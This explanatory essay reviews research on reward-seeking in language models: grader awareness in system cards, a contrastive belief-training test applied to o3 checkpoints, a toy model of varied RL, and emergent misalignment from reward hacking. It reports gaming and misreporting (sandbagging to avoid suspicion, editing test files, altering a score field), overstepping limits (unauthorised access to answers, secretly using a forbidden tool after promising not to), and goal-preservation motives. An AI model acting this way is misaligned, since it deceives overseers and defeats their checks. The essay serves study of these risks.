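Højmark and colleagues review several system cards from 2026, which are AI companies' reports on testing new models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to exploit and tasks that were not, and the difference grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation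 of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

The Fable result shows that the representation helped the model score well, but not that the model cared about the score. A student who studies the marking scheme may also care about the subject. A case in the Claude Mythos Preview system card is harder to interpret charitably. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was clearly acting on its beliefs about an observer, but it might have been protecting its score or just avoiding detection.

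Ordinary tests cannot settle such cases. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that does what the developer wants behaves the same as a model that does what the grader rewards. Developers try to build graders that reward what they want as often as possible, and the more they succeed, the harder it is to tell the two models apart.

Researchers can test whether a model follows the grader or the user by stating in the prompt that the two want different things, but models often recognise this as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it looked loyal to users while trying to please a grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reacted to almost any mention of reward with several layers of reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think, so researchers could read nearly any motive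 into the result.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Before the test, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as though a false claim were true. A "belief" here is information that the model can recall and act on without seeing it in the prompt.

For example, one copy of a model trains on about 9,200 documents. Half describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. The other half describe users who prefer for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. A second copy trains on the same number of documents with the two preferences swapped. Neither style is more correct, so a model's choice between them should mostly reflect habit or an attempt to please the grader or the users.

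The researchers first tried giving the model only one party's preference, but this didn't work. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and started using list comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal was to help users could follow the grader's taste because it assumed that users shared it. Giving the grader and the users opposing preferences rules out this explanation.

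The documents also never describe how AI systems behave, which was a sensible precaution because a model might copy the description. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack rewards could raise or lower the amount of hacking, even without demonstrating it.

After this training, both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculate the grader gap:

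gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

Here f is a feature, such as list comprehensions, and R is the share of answers that contain it. The following scores for three models are invented.

| Model's tendency | Comprehensions when the grader wants them | Comprehensions when users want them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
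| Usually follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Uses comprehensions out of habit | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The subtraction cancels the third model's habit, which would have looked like obedience to the grader if the researchers had tested only the first copy.

A rate near 100% has little room to rise, so the team used log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), for most comparisons. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds. In log-odds, the first model's gap is 1.39 + 0.85, or about 2.2.

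### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation that they expected to matter little. They used 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

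Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents, which should have widened all the gaps. The trend was clear on short Python problems, but weaker and less consistent on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

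Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
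|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as unacceptable. It then reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests didn't pass, so it promised never to use the tool, then used it without telling the user. The checkpoints differed in a similar way in a second evaluation, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

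The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior much more. The copy that learned this kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, and might not last if it expected no grader.

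Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. This makes either copy's percentage harder to interpret on its own, but it doesn't affect the difference between the two copies, because honesty came up equally often in both sets of documents.

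The results are consistent with Alex Turner's prediction that trained systems will not mainly pursue the reward signal. Breaking the promise also finished the task, so the model never had to choose between finishing the task and getting a higher reward. It also did not try to change the reward signal itself.

### Does the test measure reward-seeking?

Nobody knows in advance what o3 is aiming at, so the researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the training had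 apparently not fully overcome this.

A better check came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained separately. Both had learned through reinforcement learning to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. It was 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had already noticed that the first model started hacking more readily than the second and wrote more about reward.

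The invented documents did not mention editing test files. If the model had learned only to edit test files, whether the grader liked list comprehensions should not have affected its behavior, so the training seems to have produced a broader tendency to please graders. Training that rewards reward hacking can apparently increase reward-seeking, even though the two are different.

The method still has serious limits. Training on the documents creates a new model, which might differ from the original in more than the intended belief. Models failed to recall the documents in some of the more complicated tasks, so a small gap could mean either that a model ignores graders or that it forgot what the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. The evidence that reward-seeking increases over training comes from a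 single run without the safety training that developers normally add before release.

The method may also stop working. In the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works only because developers don't yet use it during training, so models haven't learned to distrust such documents. The researchers have a related concern that a model that noticed the change to its beliefs might hide how it would otherwise behave.

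*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with checkpoints available from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too narrow to produce it. The documents may also need more work, in which case the failure would be uninformative, as Højmark and colleagues warn. For now, the result should lower our confidence that reinforcement learning usually produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't cast much doubt on what happened to o3.

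The Olmo models did come to mention tests more often. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often they wrote that someone might be evaluating them. The rate was about 1% during the initial training on text. It rose when the models trained on example answers, fell sharply when they trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. In one 32-billion-parameter model, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. Together with the failed replication, this suggests that training can make a model think more about evaluation without making it defer to the grader, though nobody has measured both in the same copies of a model.

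### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in o3 but not in Olmo, something about the training or the starting model must matter. One candidate is the variety of tasks, which favours reasoning about grading over task-specific skills in the model from *Physics of RL*. In that model, the average reward on a task is

ps + (1 − p)l

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest, which rely on a local skill. Reward-seeking spreads for as long as s is higher than l.

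A simplified case shows why variety matters. Let reward-seeking start at 1% of attempts and succeed 90% of the time, while the local skills succeed 50% of the time. Practice closes this gap of 0.4 steadily over 100 rounds of training. Suppose also that a local skill learned on one kind of task is useless on the others, while a tendency to think about reward transfers completely. With N kinds of task, the log-odds of reward-seeking then rise in each round by

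N × p(1 − p)(s − l)

The first increase is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.004, with one kind of task and about 0.04 with ten. While p is small, the increase is roughly proportional to p, so reward-seeking spreads faster as it becomes more common.

| Kinds of task | Reward-seeking after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 99% |

With one kind of task, the local skill catches up long before reward-seeking becomes common, but with ten, reward-seeking takes over first. Reward-seeking needs about six kinds of task to exceed half of all attempts if it starts at 1%, and about 51 if it starts at 0.1%. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar relationship, in which a rarer starting tendency needs more varied training to become dominant. This is one reason Geodesic studies the tendencies a model has before its main reinforcement learning begins.

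In this example, reward-seeking doesn't spread if thinking about the grader earns no extra reward, because s − l is then zero and p stays at 1% however many kinds of task there are. A grader that rewards exactly the intended work would therefore remove one source of advantage. In the full model, though, reward-seeking can still become dominant without an initial advantage if it improves quickly enough with practice.

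Readers of the essay also pointed out that thinking about the grader takes effort, and if a model needs task-specific skills anyway, it may do better just to improve them. They added that arithmetic is useful across many tasks too, so a way of thinking can be widely useful without being reward-seeking. Varied training should favour anything general, including the good reasoning that developers want.

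*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it in several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that spreading a fixed amount of computation over more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

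The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because all four checkpoints came from the same run. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on a narrow set of tasks and others on a varied set, then compare their grader gaps. It would also need to measure how much reasoning about reward helps on each task, since the prediction depends on that advantage.

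### Other motives that would fit training

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would do equally well in training. A model might want high reward for a whole training episode, or only the credit that a particular action receives. It might instead seek a good score so that its developers will deploy it. As long as these aims lead to the same actions, reward strengthens all of them equally.

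The contrastive test can't separate them either. Suppose one copy of o3 wants reward for its own sake, and another wants to keep its current goals and expects a bad score to change them. Both have a reason to use whichever quotation marks the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues accept this and count both as reward-seekers. The difference would matter when no grader is present. The first copy would have nothing left to pursue, while the second could stop cooperating because the grader no longer had any power over it.

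Redwood's later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, warns that such motives may also be unstable. A deployed system with no reward to seek might reflect on its aims and settle on something more ambitious. It could then pass the new goal to other copies through shared memory, so this would have to happen only once. The argument is speculative, but it gives a reason why a model that seeks only a high score might not keep such a limited aim.

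Language models may also not have a single motive. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing models by the computations that influence their actions. Many of these computations become active only in particular contexts, which resembles shard theory's account of people. A model might try to please graders when it sees a coding task with tests, but try to please the user in conversation. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a certain range of tasks. Most of their tasks were short coding problems, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning and can easily guess what a grader will check.

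### What a rewarded hack teaches

Rewarding one bad act can also affect how a model behaves when no similar reward is available. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to hack its rewards, then trained it on coding tasks that the company used in production. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model learned to hack. It also cooperated with malicious people, attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims, though it had not been rewarded for these other behaviors.

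The policy-gradient formula from the coin game suggests how this could happen. Each connection changes by αr(1 − p)xᵢ, so a reward strengthens the connections from everything active at the time. Let x₁ represent "this test has a loophole" and x₂ represent "I am doing something my developers forbid". If both are 1 when the model cheats, the reward strengthens both connections. The connection from x₁ can affect only tasks with loopholes, but the one from x₂ could affect almost anything the model does.

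The formula also suggests a remedy. If the instructions say that exploiting the test is allowed, the model can cheat without breaking a rule. Then x₂ is 0, and the reward does not strengthen the tendency towards forbidden acts. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and it was one of three measures that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. The others were preventing the hacking and including more varied situations in safety training. The formula is only a sketch, because a real network has no single number for forbidden acts, but the experiment supports its main implication that the wider misbehaviour depended on what the hack meant in context as well as on the hack itself.

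Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial solution. They cite later work in which models still misbehaved after common remedies, but only in particular contexts. A developer who tested such a model only in other contexts would wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

Attempts to reproduce the wider misbehaviour have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built an open version of the experiment. They trained models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems with deliberate loopholes, after removing problems that a model could solve in a single try. The models reliably learned to hack, but they showed the wider misbehaviour less consistently than Anthropic's did. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only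 Setting* found no severe misbehaviour in models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

The last result raises the possibility that documents about hacking caused part of the original effect. Anthropic's model had trained on such documents in some versions of the experiment, and Hu and colleagues found that documents alone can change how often a model hacks. The documents might teach a model to associate hacking with being untrustworthy, and rewards for hacking could then strengthen that association. But the experiments also differed in their models and tasks, so this is only one explanation. Production models also learn about reward hacking from ordinary text, so leaving out the special documents doesn't remove the association entirely.

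Smaller side effects can be hard to notice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The models learned to look safe only in situations that resembled tests, to exaggerate how likely their answers were to be correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and, in the case closest to wireheading, to alter a field that contained their own score. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only the usual results would not have noticed a problem. Some shortcuts spread during further training or became harder to remove.
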